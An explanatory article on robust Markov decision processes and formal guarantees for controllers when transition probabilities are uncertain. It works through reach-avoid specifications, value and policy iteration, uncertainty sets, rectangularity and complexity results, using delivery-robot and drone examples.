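# Formal Guarantees for Controllers When the Model Is Uncertain

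## Controllers, models and what a formal guarantee says

A controller is a rule that chooses an action based on what a system has observed. Thermostats, autopilots and warehouse robots all use controllers. Formal verification proves mathematically whether a system meets its specification, a precise statement of required behaviour. For a controller, the proof also needs a model of the surroundings in which it acts, including the probability of each possible event. Engineers estimate this model from data, simplify it so that a computer can handle it, or leave parts of it out, so the proof applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate. One response is to use a set of models instead and look for a controller that meets the specification in all of them.

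### A robot and its task

Researchers mostly write such models as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, a probability for each next state. These probabilities don't depend on how the system reached its present state. In *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021) introduce MDPs with a robot on a grid of six locations, where an attempt to move east may leave the robot where it was.

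Suppose a delivery robot has to get to its charging dock. It can take a corridor that runs past a stairwell, or go around to the bottom of a ramp and climb it. People sometimes block the corridor, and the robot then returns to the start. Its wheels often slip on the ramp, and it rolls back to the bottom. It may fall on either route, which ends the run.

| State | Action | Reaches dock | Falls | Otherwise |
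|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Take corridor | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20, back at start |
| Start | Go round to ramp | 0 | 0 | 1.00, at foot of ramp |
| Foot of ramp | Climb | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.50, back at foot |

In an MDP, a controller is usually called a "policy". The simplest policies assign one action to each state, for example "at the start, take the corridor". A policy can also depend on everything that has happened so far, or choose actions at random. Neither helps when the task is only to reach a target, because some policy with one fixed action per state is already optimal. A task whose steps must happen in order, such as collecting a parcel before docking, can require memory.

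The robot's specification is to reach the dock without falling first, with probability at least 0.9. Requirements of this shape, where the system must reach a target region and stay out of an unsafe one on the way, go by the name of reach-avoid specifications. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about how events follow one another, has a compact form for them:

$$P_{\ge 0.9}\,[\,\neg\mathit{hazard}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{dock}\,]$$

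The sign ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the robot must stay out of the hazard until it reaches the dock, and it must reach the dock eventually. The formula sets no time limit, so a robot that took a week would satisfy it. An engineer who needs a limit must bound the number of steps, for example by writing U with a superscript ≤ 20.

### Checking a policy and computing one

Probabilistic model checking automatically checks a probabilistic model against a formula of this kind. Unlike testing, it covers every behaviour the model allows, not only the runs that somebody tried. The models can be very large. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) cites an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that covered models with more than ten billion states.

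Verifying a given controller is the easier task, because once the policy is fixed, only chance is left. Let *x* be the probability that a robot at the foot of the ramp, which always climbs, ends up at the dock. Each attempt takes it to the dock with probability 0.46 and back to the foot of the ramp with probability 0.50, so *x* = 0.46 + 0.50*x*, which gives 0.92. For a robot that always takes the corridor, the same calculation is *x* = 0.72 + 0.20*x*, which gives 0.90, so both policies meet the specification.

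Synthesis leaves the choice open and computes a policy together with a proof that it meets the specification, so the result is "correct by construction". In the formal definition that Kwiatkowska and colleagues use, verifying an MDP means showing that the formula holds under every possible policy. If the requirement rises to 0.91, verification fails because the corridor reaches only 0.90, but synthesis succeeds by choosing the ramp. The field has moved from verification towards synthesis, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues find the shift most apparent in robotics and autonomous systems.

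The standard algorithm for synthesis is value iteration. It gives each state a number *V*(*s*), an estimate of the best achievable probability of success from there. The dock has value 1 and the hazard 0, permanently, and every other state starts at 0. The algorithm then sweeps over the states again and again, applying the rule

$$V^{(n+1)}(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V^{(n)}(s')$$

where *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. In words: for each action, average the current values of the places it may lead to, and keep the best average. The values climb towards the true optimum, and the optimal policy takes, in each state, an action that attains the maximum. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give this rule along with versions for rewards and costs.

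In the robot example, value iteration can appear to converge too early. After one sweep, the start has value 0.72, from the corridor, while the foot of the ramp has 0.46. The start's value reaches 0.8997 after five sweeps and 0.8999 after six, still from the corridor, so it appears to have settled at 0.90. On the seventh sweep the ramp overtakes the corridor, and the start's value continues rising to 0.92. The ramp's advantage takes longer to reach the start because the ramp needs more attempts. Values that look steady therefore don't prove that value iteration has converged, and some model checkers now use variants that guarantee a bound on the remaining error.

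### Chance and ignorance

Every probability in the table describes randomness in the environment itself, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. The table does not represent epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge about the environment, including doubt about whether the table's probabilities are correct.

Nobody can predict the next flip of a coin known to be exactly fair, and flipping it more often does not help, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the coin's bias is unknown, the bias is a second source of uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives a worked version of this example, in which someone who had flipped the coin a thousand times would know the bias far better, although each flip would remain as random as before.

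A model can include randomness without being uncertain. Badings (2025), in a doctoral thesis on verification under uncertainty, gives the example of a drone that flies for an hour in weak, medium or strong wind. If each wind has probability exactly one third in each half-hour, the distance flown is random but the model is fully known. If those probabilities are estimated from a limited weather record, the model is uncertain. For the robot, a fall on the ramp is aleatoric, while doubt about whether the chance of that fall is 0.04 or 0.06 is epistemic.

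*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction between randomness and ignorance has a definite meaning only inside a chosen model. A coin toss looks random, for example, but a physicist who knew the coin's full state in mid-air could predict how it lands better than chance, so the apparent randomness is ignorance. This dependence on the model does little harm in control, since the engineer has to choose a model anyway.

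A second objection matters more in practice. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data remove, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a counterexample in which all the data come from one situation and the question concerns another. A hidden fact determines the answer in the second situation but leaves no trace in the first, so more data from the first never help, while one observation from the second settles the question. A robot that has always taken the corridor is in a similar position, since its logs may cover a million trips and still contain nothing about the ramp. More data therefore reduce epistemic uncertainty provided that they come from the situation the question concerns.

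### When the model is wrong

Small errors in a model can have large effects because a controller acts many times and the errors compound. Suppose a task needs 100 independent steps to succeed in a row. If each step succeeds with probability 0.999, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. If the true figure is 0.995, the task succeeds with probability about 0.61. Ordinary testing may well miss this difference, because a step that succeeds with probability 0.995 has more than a one-in-three chance of passing 200 trials without a failure. An engineer who concluded from such a record that 0.999 was about right could then give a valid proof that the modelled task succeeds with probability about 0.90, even though the real probability is about 0.61.

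An error in the model can also lead engineers to choose the wrong policy. Suppose they estimated the ramp's probabilities from fifty climbs, of which 23 ended at the dock, two in a fall and 25 back at the foot. If just one of the 23 had ended in a fall instead, the table would give each climb a 0.06 probability of a fall and a 0.44 probability of reaching the dock, in place of 0.04 and 0.46. The robot would then eventually reach the dock by the ramp with probability 0.88 instead of 0.92, and the corridor, still at 0.90, would be the better choice. If 0.06 and 0.44 are the true probabilities, the robot runs a policy that is provably optimal in its model but misses its specification, which the corridor policy would have met.

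The example is deliberately sensitive, with two routes close in value, but *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes optimal policies as usually highly sensitive to small perturbations. *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty* (Parker, 2025) gives the same warning, using a robot grid in which a few transition probabilities are changed slightly. This sensitivity is partly due to maximisation, which selects the action that looks best in the model, and an action can look best because somebody overestimated its value.

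The proof is still correct, but only for the building as modeled. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a study of assumptions in computer-controlled physical systems, distinguishes between two kinds of guarantee. An "abstract guarantee" is a result about the model alone, which a theorem prover can establish. An "operational guarantee" concerns the machine in its real environment. Moving from an abstract guarantee to an operational one requires assumptions about how the model corresponds to the machine, which the proof does not supply.

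### Two forms of claim

The usual formal guarantee is that a property holds in one particular model. The alternative is to guarantee that it holds in every model the engineers consider possible. Robust MDPs, the subject of the next section, are the standard way to specify such a set of models.

The robot's best route differs between the two claims. In the original table, the ramp has a 0.92 probability of success and the corridor 0.90. If the chance of a fall on the ramp can lie anywhere from 0.04 to 0.06, with the chance of rolling back unchanged, the ramp's probability of success lies between 0.88 and 0.92, and only 0.88 is guaranteed in every model. The corridor's probability is still 0.90, so a controller computed for the whole set takes the corridor, even though the ramp is better under the best single estimate. For the drone, wind probabilities of exactly one third give an average of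 100 km in the hour. When Badings lets the probability of strong wind range from 0.2 to 0.5 and that of weak wind from 0.15 to 0.4, the average is at least 96.5 km whatever the true values in those ranges. This lower figure still holds under errors in the weather record that would make the 100 km figure wrong.

"Trustworthy by design", as applied to such controllers, means only that the designers write down what they do not know about the model, and compute the controller and its guarantee to allow for it. The guarantee still assumes that the truth lies inside the uncertainty set. In the robot's case the set covered only the ramp. The corridor's figures are estimates too, but were kept exact for convenience. If the corridor's chance of a fall could be even slightly above 0.08, with a correspondingly lower chance of arrival, its guarantee would drop below 0.9 and neither route would provably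 meet the specification. Engineers can use this result better before the robot is built than after. Wider sets also make controllers more cautious. In *Intelligent and Dependable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Jansen, 2023), the policies for a spacecraft that has to keep clear of other objects in orbit become more conservative as the uncertainty in the model grows.

The methods come from three fields. Model checking supplied the temporal logic and the exhaustive algorithms. Its probabilistic branch began in the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct, and its tools, such as PRISM and Storm, now handle control problems as well. Operations research supplied much of the theory of MDPs, and also robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that remain valid for every value of the uncertain quantities in a given set. Control engineering supplied robust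 control, the design of a single controller that keeps a whole family of physical systems stable. In an interview with Junges (2026), in *Embracing Uncertainty in Verification and Control*, Badings described control theorists as working with complicated dynamics and simple goals such as stability, and verification researchers as working with elaborate specifications and finite models. He said that many modern systems need both, and that the traditional analysis of Markov models assumes that the dynamics are known exactly, an assumption that "almost never holds in reality".

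## Describing an uncertain model as a set of models

A robust MDP has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, but in place of one table of probabilities it has an uncertainty set, which contains every table that the engineers consider possible. If 𝒫 stands for that set, the delivery robot needs the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \Pr{}_{\pi}^{P}\,[\,\neg\mathit{hazard}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{dock}\,]$$

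In words: for each policy, find the table under which it does worst, and then take the policy whose worst result is best.

Researchers treat this as a game. In each state the controller picks an action, an opponent called "nature" picks probabilities for the next state from the uncertainty set, and chance then draws the next state. Nature represents the worst case. If a policy achieves some result whatever nature picks from the set, it achieves at least that result under the true probabilities, as long as they lie in the set. On the ramp, nature picks the 0.06 chance of a fall used to calculate the guarantee of 0.88.

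The guarantee depends on the set of models and, as Suilen and colleagues point out, on two further rules: whether nature's choice in one part of the model restricts its choice in another, and whether its earlier choices restrict its later ones. The same intervals can give quite different worst cases under different rules.

### Where the model came from

Suilen and colleagues trace robust MDPs back to two earlier models. Formal-methods researchers used the first, the interval Markov chain, for systems without a controller. The second, the bounded-parameter MDP of Givan, Leach and Dean (2000), came from AI research and puts a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability.

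Operations researchers then developed a more general theory. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) assigned a set of possible distributions to each state-action pair and proved that the main results for ordinary MDPs still hold when these sets have a property he named "rectangularity". El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005), also concerned about errors in estimated probabilities, independently reached a similar formulation.

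According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of the field, both works treated rectangularity as essential for efficient computation but did not prove it. The review credits Bagnell and colleagues (2001) and Wiesemann and colleagues (2013) with proving that the problem is NP-hard for general sets, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Wiesemann and colleagues also determined how complicated a policy must be for each kind of set.

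### Four ways to write down the set

An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound, and nature may pick any values within the bounds that add up to one. The requirement that they add up to one can tighten the bounds. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to one state with probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The first probability can't be 0.5, because the second would then have to be 0.5, which is above its upper bound of 0.4. The worst case for the first probability is therefore 0.6.

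Intervals suit estimates with a separate margin of error for each transition. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) uses them for systems with several decision-makers because they keep the computation tractable while capturing "bounded but unstructured estimation errors". The main limitation of intervals is this lack of structure, since an interval MDP cannot express that two transitions depend on the same unknown cause.

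The usual definition also requires every transition with an upper bound above zero to have a lower bound above zero, so there is no uncertainty about which transitions are possible. Suppose the robot waits at a door that opens each minute with some probability between *l* and 0.5. If *l* is 0.001, the robot eventually gets through with probability one. If *l* is zero, nature can keep the door shut for ever, and the probability of getting through drops to zero. Algorithms that work on the graph of possible transitions cannot easily handle this jump, although Suilen and colleagues note that statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from sampled runs, offers ways to avoid the restriction.

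An L1 set limits the total error instead. The engineer supplies an estimated distribution *P̃* for each state and action, together with a distance *d*, and nature may choose any distribution *P* with

$$\sum_{s'}\left|P(s,a,s')-\tilde P(s,a,s')\right|\le d(s,a)$$

The sum counts both the probability added to one outcome and the probability taken from another, so nature can move at most *d*/2. The robot's original estimate for a climb was 0.46 for the dock, 0.04 for a fall and 0.50 for rolling back. If *d* is 0.04, nature does the most harm by moving 0.02 from the dock to the fall, which again gives a 0.88 probability of eventually reaching the dock.

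With three outcomes, intervals of plus or minus 0.02 around the same estimate would permit the same distributions. With more outcomes, the two kinds of set differ. If an action has ten equally likely results, intervals of that width let nature raise five of them and lower the other five, moving a total probability of 0.10, while the L1 set still limits it to 0.02. However, an L1 set cannot represent that the engineers know one outcome's probability better than another's. It can also contain distributions that give some probability to an outcome with an estimate of zero, so engineers who want to keep the graph fixed must exclude these distributions separately.

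He and Parker list L^p balls, which include L1 sets, among the models for which computing values is often intractable. That difficulty doesn't seem to apply to the L1 sets described here, since Suilen and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the worst distribution when each state and action has its own set.

When the engineers have only a few distinct possibilities in mind, they can use a multiple-environment MDP, which is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions, one of which is the true model. Suppose the robot's dock is behind either the left or the right of two doors, depending on which of two floor plans the builders followed, and the wrong door leads back to the start. The MDPs in the list can have different transitions, as they do here. A robot that tries one door and then the other is certain to arrive. If the engineers instead gave each door a separate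 probability range from 0 to 1, the set would include a model in which both doors fail, and the guaranteed probability of arriving would be zero.

A list covers only the models on it, so a building halfway between two listed ones gets no guarantee. Long lists also take a lot of computation. Suilen and colleagues report that deciding whether a single policy reaches a target with probability one in every environment is PSPACE-complete when the list can have any length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. The problem resembles control with a hidden state, and the usual methods convert it into that form.

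Parametric MDPs express dependence most directly, because their transition probabilities are formulas that can share the same unknown. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car with an unknown mass between 950 and 1050 kg. The mass affects how the car accelerates at every speed. A model with mass as a parameter gives the car the same mass in every state, whereas a model with separate intervals at each speed would allow the mass to change from one state to the next.

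In parameter synthesis, the standard problem for parametric MDPs, the goal is to determine whether some parameter values exist for which every policy meets the specification. For example, a designer may want to know how reliable a sensor must be. In robust control, the goal is to determine whether a single policy meets the specification for every parameter value. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a 2023 comparison of verification tools, also puts software for parametric models and for robust decision-making in separate categories. Four tools supported parametric models, and neither category included performance tests.

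### Rectangularity and its price

An uncertainty set is rectangular when nature can choose the probabilities in one place without regard to its choices elsewhere. In the strict version, (*s*, *a*)-rectangularity, each pair of state and action has its own set, and every combination of members is allowed:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{(s,a)}$$

Interval MDPs and the L1 sets above have this form. The weaker version, *s*-rectangularity, permits links between actions in the same state but not between different states. If the delivery robot stood at a junction where one wet patch affected both exits, an *s*-rectangular set could link the chances of slipping at the two exits, but it couldn't link them to the same patch's effect further along the route.

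The drawback of assuming independence is easiest to see with a single shared unknown. A drone too weak to fly against the wind has to cross a bay from west to east and come back. On each leg, the wind blows from the west with probability *p* and otherwise from the east, independently of the other leg. The engineers know only that *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7. The drone needs a west wind going out and an east wind coming home, so it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and lowest at either end of the range, where it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

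A rectangular model gives each leg its own range for the chance of a west wind, so the two chances can differ. In the worst case, the chance is 0.3 on the outward leg and 0.7 on the return. The chance of an east wind on the return is then 0.3, and the result is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. No single value of *p* produces this. The bound is still sound because the rectangular set contains every combination that can occur, and the many impossible combinations it also contains can lower the worst case but cannot raise it.

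A bound that is too low can also lead to a worse decision. Suppose the drone could instead take a ferry that completes the trip with a known probability of 0.15. A controller computed from the rectangular set would choose the ferry, even though the flight is guaranteed to succeed with a probability of at least 0.21. The ratio between the true worst case and the rectangular bound also grows with repetition. It is 2.3 for one round trip but more than five for two in a row, where the true worst case is about 0.044 and the rectangular bound about 0.008.

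If the chance of a west wind can change between the outward flight and the return, then 0.3 followed by 0.7 is possible and 0.09 is the correct worst case. It is too low only if the chance cannot change. Assuming independence is harmful only when the engineers know of a link between the probabilities and the model leaves it out.

### What nature sees and whether its choice is final

In an *s*-rectangular set, the worst case also depends on whether nature sees the controller's latest action before choosing. Suilen and colleagues illustrate this with a controller that chooses once between two actions, *a* and *b*. Action *a* gives a reward of 50 with probability *x* and 100 otherwise. Action *b* gives 100 with probability *x* and 50 otherwise. Nature chooses *x* between 0.1 and 0.9, and the same *x* applies to both actions.

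If nature sees the action, it chooses *x* = 0.9 in response to *a* and *x* = 0.1 in response to *b*. Either way, the expected reward is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55. If nature does not see the action, it chooses *x* = 0.5 in the survey's example, which gives an expected reward of 75 for either action.

Both figures are right, but the controller has to toss a coin to be sure of 75. If it always takes *a*, nature can work out the policy in advance and choose *x* = 0.9 without watching, and the value falls back to 55. If it takes each action with probability one half, the expected reward is

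$$\tfrac12(100-50x)+\tfrac12(50+50x)=75$$

for every *x*, so nature has nothing to exploit. The coin helps only while its outcome stays hidden. Rasouli and Saghafian show that when nature has perfect information about the controller's actions, a randomised policy cannot improve on deterministic ones.

The wind doesn't react to the drone's coin toss, so an engineer can reasonably use the figure that assumes nature does not see the action. If *x* summarised the behaviour of people who move after seeing which way a robot turns, 55 would be the safer figure. For (*s*, *a*)-rectangular sets, it makes no difference whether nature sees the action, because its choice for one action does not restrict its choice for another.

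The other rule determines whether nature can change its choice over time. Under static uncertainty, nature chooses the probabilities for a state and action once and must use them at every later visit. Under dynamic uncertainty, it may choose new probabilities at each visit. Iyengar introduced these terms, and El Ghaoui and Nilim called the same two cases time-stationary and time-varying.

On the ramp, it makes no difference whether the chance of a fall is fixed or varies between climbs. Even if nature can vary it between 0.04 and 0.06, the worst case is 0.06 every time, since that is the most harmful value at each attempt. Iyengar proved that the worst-case values for fixed and varying probabilities are equal in (*s*, *a*)-rectangular models when the controller and nature both use stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. So although rectangular guarantees are cautious,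 they have the advantage that a bound computed for fixed but unknown probabilities also holds if the probabilities drift within the set.

A controller can learn from experience only if what it is learning about does not change. In the two-door example, if the dock stays in one place, the robot needs at most two attempts, because a failure at one door reveals that the dock is behind the other. If somebody can move the dock between attempts, a robot that tries left and then right may miss it both times.

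*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relates the choice to what the engineers believe about the real environment. A nature whose choice does not change over time is appropriate if the environment is an MDP with the same states and actions but unknown probabilities. If the outcome also depends on variables that neither the sensors nor the model captures, the environment will not look like an MDP to the controller, and a nature that reacts to the whole history may describe it better. For example, if a robot can't sense how wet the floor is, its chance of slipping now depends on whether it slipped a minute ago.

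### How complicated the policy and the computation become

Wiesemann and colleagues worked out the consequences for static uncertainty and discounted rewards, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by a fixed factor. The table gives their results as Suilen and colleagues restate them. A set is convex if every mixture of two members is also a member. "Complexity" means how hard it is to compute the worst-case value of a given policy.

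| Uncertainty set | Rectangularity | Policies that suffice | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | (*s*, *a*)-rectangular | Stationary, deterministic | Polynomial |
| Convex | *s*-rectangular | Stationary, randomised | Polynomial |
| Convex | None | History-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex | (*s*, *a*)-rectangular | Stationary, deterministic | NP-hard |
| Nonconvex | *s*-rectangular | History-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |
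| Nonconvex | None | History-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |

The two-door example shows why a nonconvex *s*-rectangular set can require a policy with both memory and randomness. The set has two members, "dock on the left" and "dock on the right", and the link between the doors lies within a single state. Suppose arrival is worth 0.9 on the first attempt, 0.81 on the second, and 10% less on each further attempt. A robot that always tries left and then right is guaranteed only 0.81. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every attempt and remembers nothing gets about 0.82 on average. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose the first door and then tries the other averages 0.855, the mean of 0.9 and 0.81, which is the most any policy can guarantee.

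Adding all the mixtures makes the set convex. In one of these mixtures, each door leads to the dock half the time, so remembering a failure doesn't help, because the failed door is as likely as the other to lead to the dock on the next attempt. The best guarantee falls to 0.82, and a memoryless controller that chooses a door by coin toss attains it, as expected from the second row of the table.

The NP-hard entry for nonconvex (*s*, *a*)-rectangular sets comes from sets whose constraints are so intricate that finding the worst member at even one state and action is hard. Nonconvexity alone does not make the problem hard. Nature minimises an average at each state and action, and the minimum of an average over a set does not change when all mixtures of its members are added. A short list of alternative distributions for each action is therefore easy to handle, even though it is nonconvex.

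Dependence between states causes a different difficulty. Value iteration and related methods handle one state at a time, which works if the worst-case probabilities at each state can be chosen independently of the others. When states share a parameter, the value that is worst at one state may help the controller at another. For example, *p* = 0.3 hurts the drone on its way out but helps it on its way home. Finding the worst case then requires considering all the states together, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of parameters.

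A small construction turns this into a proof. It starts with a list of yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions that each mention three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". In the model built from these lists, the controller has no choices. Each run draws one condition at random and checks its three parts in turn. Each unknown has one parameter, from 0 to 1, that gives the probability that a check finds it true, and nature must set all the parameters before the run begins. The run fails as soon as it finds a part that holds, and succeeds if it finds none.

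Nature can reduce the probability of success to zero only if some assignment of true and false meets every condition on the list. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, so computing the exact worst case is also NP-hard, even with a convex set and a fixed policy. If the engineers drop the links and let A be true in one condition and false in the next, the computation becomes trivial, because nature can then make every run fail and the bound is zero whether or not a consistent assignment exists.

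Researchers have proposed several intermediate forms of rectangularity to try to keep some dependence while still allowing efficient computation. In *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) found that if the method has to work for any rewards, only *s*-rectangular sets allow efficient computation, with (*s*, *a*)-rectangular sets as a special case. In a 2025 presentation of the work, Grand-Clément and colleagues also reported many models that are tractable in a weaker sense. When an unknown such as the wind or the mass of the car affects many states, an engineer must therefore find special structure in the task, accept a computation that may not finish, or settle for the lower rectangular bound.

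## Computing a controller with a worst-case guarantee

Under the strict form of rectangularity, an algorithm can find the worst case one state at a time. For a reach-avoid task, the guaranteed probabilities of success satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')$$

Here 𝒫(*s*, *a*) contains the distributions that nature may pick after action *a* in state *s*. As in an ordinary MDP, the dock has value 1 and the hazard 0. The only change is the minimum, which means that nature picks the distribution with the lowest average value over the next states. If the task has rewards, the reward for the action is added to the minimum, and any discount factor multiplies the sum over next states.

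### The worst distribution for one action

Finding the minimum is a small optimisation problem, and for intervals it takes little more than sorting the successors by value. For example, suppose an action has three possible successors, with the values and intervals in the table. The algorithm first assigns each successor its lower bound, which uses 0.6 of the probability and leaves 0.4. It then raises the successors' probabilities in order, starting with the lowest value, each as far as its interval and the remaining probability allow. The first successor's probability rises by 0.3 to its upper bound, the second's rises by the remaining 0.1, and the third's stays at its lower bound.

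| Value of successor | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average value | | 0.39 | 0.66 |

The worst case is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.39. This is the minimum because, under any other permitted distribution, nature could still lower the average by shifting probability to a less valuable successor. Going through the successors from highest to lowest value gives the best case, 0.66.

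For an L1 set, nature takes probability from the most valuable successors and gives it all to the least valuable one. If the estimated probabilities of the same three successors are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and the permitted distance is 0.2, nature moves 0.1 from the third successor to the first, which lowers the average from 0.57 to 0.48. Sets with other linear constraints require solving a linear program for each state and action. According to Suilen and colleagues, whether a robust MDP is tractable depends mainly on whether this inner problem is easy.

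### Value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration sets the value of every state except the dock to 0, then applies the equation in repeated sweeps. In each sweep, it finds the worst-case distribution for every state and action, computes the average under that distribution, and keeps the best action in each state. It must solve the inner problem again in each sweep because the order of the successors can change as their values change.

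For the delivery robot, the chance of a fall on each climb is between 0.04 and 0.06, and the figures for the corridor are exact. After one sweep, the guaranteed value is 0.72 at the start and 0.44 at the foot of the ramp. After three sweeps, the values are 0.893 and 0.77, and they approach 0.90 and 0.88. In the nominal model, the ramp became the better choice on the seventh sweep. With the interval, it never becomes better, so the robust policy takes the corridor.

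Robust policy iteration computes the worst-case value of a complete policy in every state, then checks whether taking a different first action and following the old policy afterward would have a better worst case. It switches actions in the states where this helps and stops when no switch does. Suppose the robot's first policy is to use the ramp, which guarantees 0.88. Trying the corridor once, and going to the ramp if people block the way, would guarantee 0.72 + 0.20 × 0.88 = 0.896, so the algorithm switches to the corridor. The new policy guarantees 0.90. Going to the ramp still guarantees only 0.88, so the algorithm stops.

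Suilen and colleagues report that policy iteration seems to be the preferred method for robust MDPs, although experiments on ordinary MDPs suggest the opposite. The usual explanation is that policy iteration solves fewer inner problems, which can take a lot of computation when the uncertainty sets are complicated. Suilen and colleagues knew of no extensive experiments that confirmed this.

A third method for ordinary MDPs, writing the whole problem as one linear program, does not work when the model is uncertain. For a fixed policy, each state's value must be no higher than the average under every distribution in the set, and these conditions are linear. When the controller also chooses the action, the value needs to meet the conditions for only one of the actions, which is not a linear requirement. Iyengar had already noted that the resulting problem is nonconvex.

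If the set is only *s*-rectangular, the controller may need to randomise, as in the example where a coin toss raised the guarantee from 55 to 75. Each update must then find the best mixture of actions against nature's joint response. Fast updates exist for several kinds of set, including L1 sets, but the method depends on the kind of set.

### Tasks that need memory

The robust Bellman equation applies to tasks that require reaching one region while avoiding another. For a richer task, engineers first translate the temporal-logic formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks progress through the task. Suppose a robot must collect a parcel before docking. The automaton starts in the state "no parcel" and moves to "parcel" when the robot reaches the collection point. Docking counts as success in "parcel" and as failure in "no parcel".

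The algorithm then builds a product model, in which each state pairs a location with a stage of progress. Ten locations and two stages give twenty pairs, and the task becomes reaching a successful pair. A policy that assigns one action to each pair gives the robot the memory it needs, because the robot only has to remember its current stage.

In a robust model, the product can also make the guarantee more conservative, because the worst case can then use different probabilities for the same corridor before and after the robot collects the parcel. If the true probabilities don't change, the bound may be lower than necessary, as it was for the drone whose two flights depended on the same wind.

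Some tasks never end, such as returning to the dock again and again. These tasks, like reaching and avoiding, are "ω-regular" objectives, all of which a parity condition can express. In one version, each state of the product has a number, called a colour, and a run succeeds if the highest colour that appears infinitely often is even. If states at the dock have colour 2 and all others have colour 1, a run succeeds exactly when the robot keeps coming back to the dock.

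*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for computing the exact worst-case probability of meeting a parity condition. Earlier work could only determine whether the controller could guarantee success with probability one, or with some probability above zero. The paper assumes (*s*, *a*)-rectangular uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities, and proves that the controller and nature each have an optimal policy that makes one fixed choice in each state of the product.

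To evaluate a given policy, their algorithm first finds the groups of states where nature can keep the robot forever and make the highest recurring colour odd. Reaching such a group counts as failure. The algorithm then computes the worst-case probability with a linear program that treats probability as a flow. One unit enters at the start, splits at each state according to nature's choices, and ends in success or failure.

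Improving the policy takes more than the usual comparison of actions. Suppose the robot must keep returning to the dock, but its current policy waits at the start forever, and the only exit from the dock leads back to the start. Every state, including the dock, then has value 0. Going to the dock once and then resuming the old policy also has value 0, so changing a single action doesn't improve the value, even if the robot could shuttle between the two without fail. When comparing actions yields no improvement, the algorithm therefore examines each group of states with equal value and looks for a policy that is certain to succeed if nature tries to keep the robot in that group.

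### What exact answers cost

The complexity table in the previous section covers evaluating a given policy. Finding the best policy is a separate problem, and its difficulty depends partly on how the engineers write down the uncertainty set. Every set with linear constraints has corners, and if the input lists them all, an algorithm can treat each corner as a move in a game between the controller and nature. But the list can be very long. An action with ten equally likely outcomes and an interval of plus or minus 0.02 around each probability has a set with 252 corners, and with twenty outcomes the set has 184,756.

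Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, assumes that the input gives the inequalities instead, as is usual in practice, and considers whether some policy can guarantee at least a given discounted reward. For (*s*, *a*)-rectangular sets, an algorithm can compute the exact worst-case value of a fixed policy in polynomial time. Deciding whether such a policy exists is therefore in NP, the class of problems where a proposed solution can be checked quickly even if finding one is slow. For *s*-rectangular sets, where the policy may have to randomise, Pérez proves only that the problem is in PSPACE.

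Robust policy iteration takes polynomial time if the discount factor γ is fixed. The bound on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than 1/(1 − γ), so it becomes very large when distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. A polynomial-time algorithm that worked for every discount factor would also solve parity games, which are played on a graph without chance and won according to which colours recur infinitely often. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question.

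Asadi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for parity conditions. Deciding whether the worst-case probability reaches a threshold is in both NP and coNP, so a computer can quickly check a yes answer given a good policy for the controller, and a no answer given a harmful policy for nature. The problem is also at least as hard as solving parity games with chance, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

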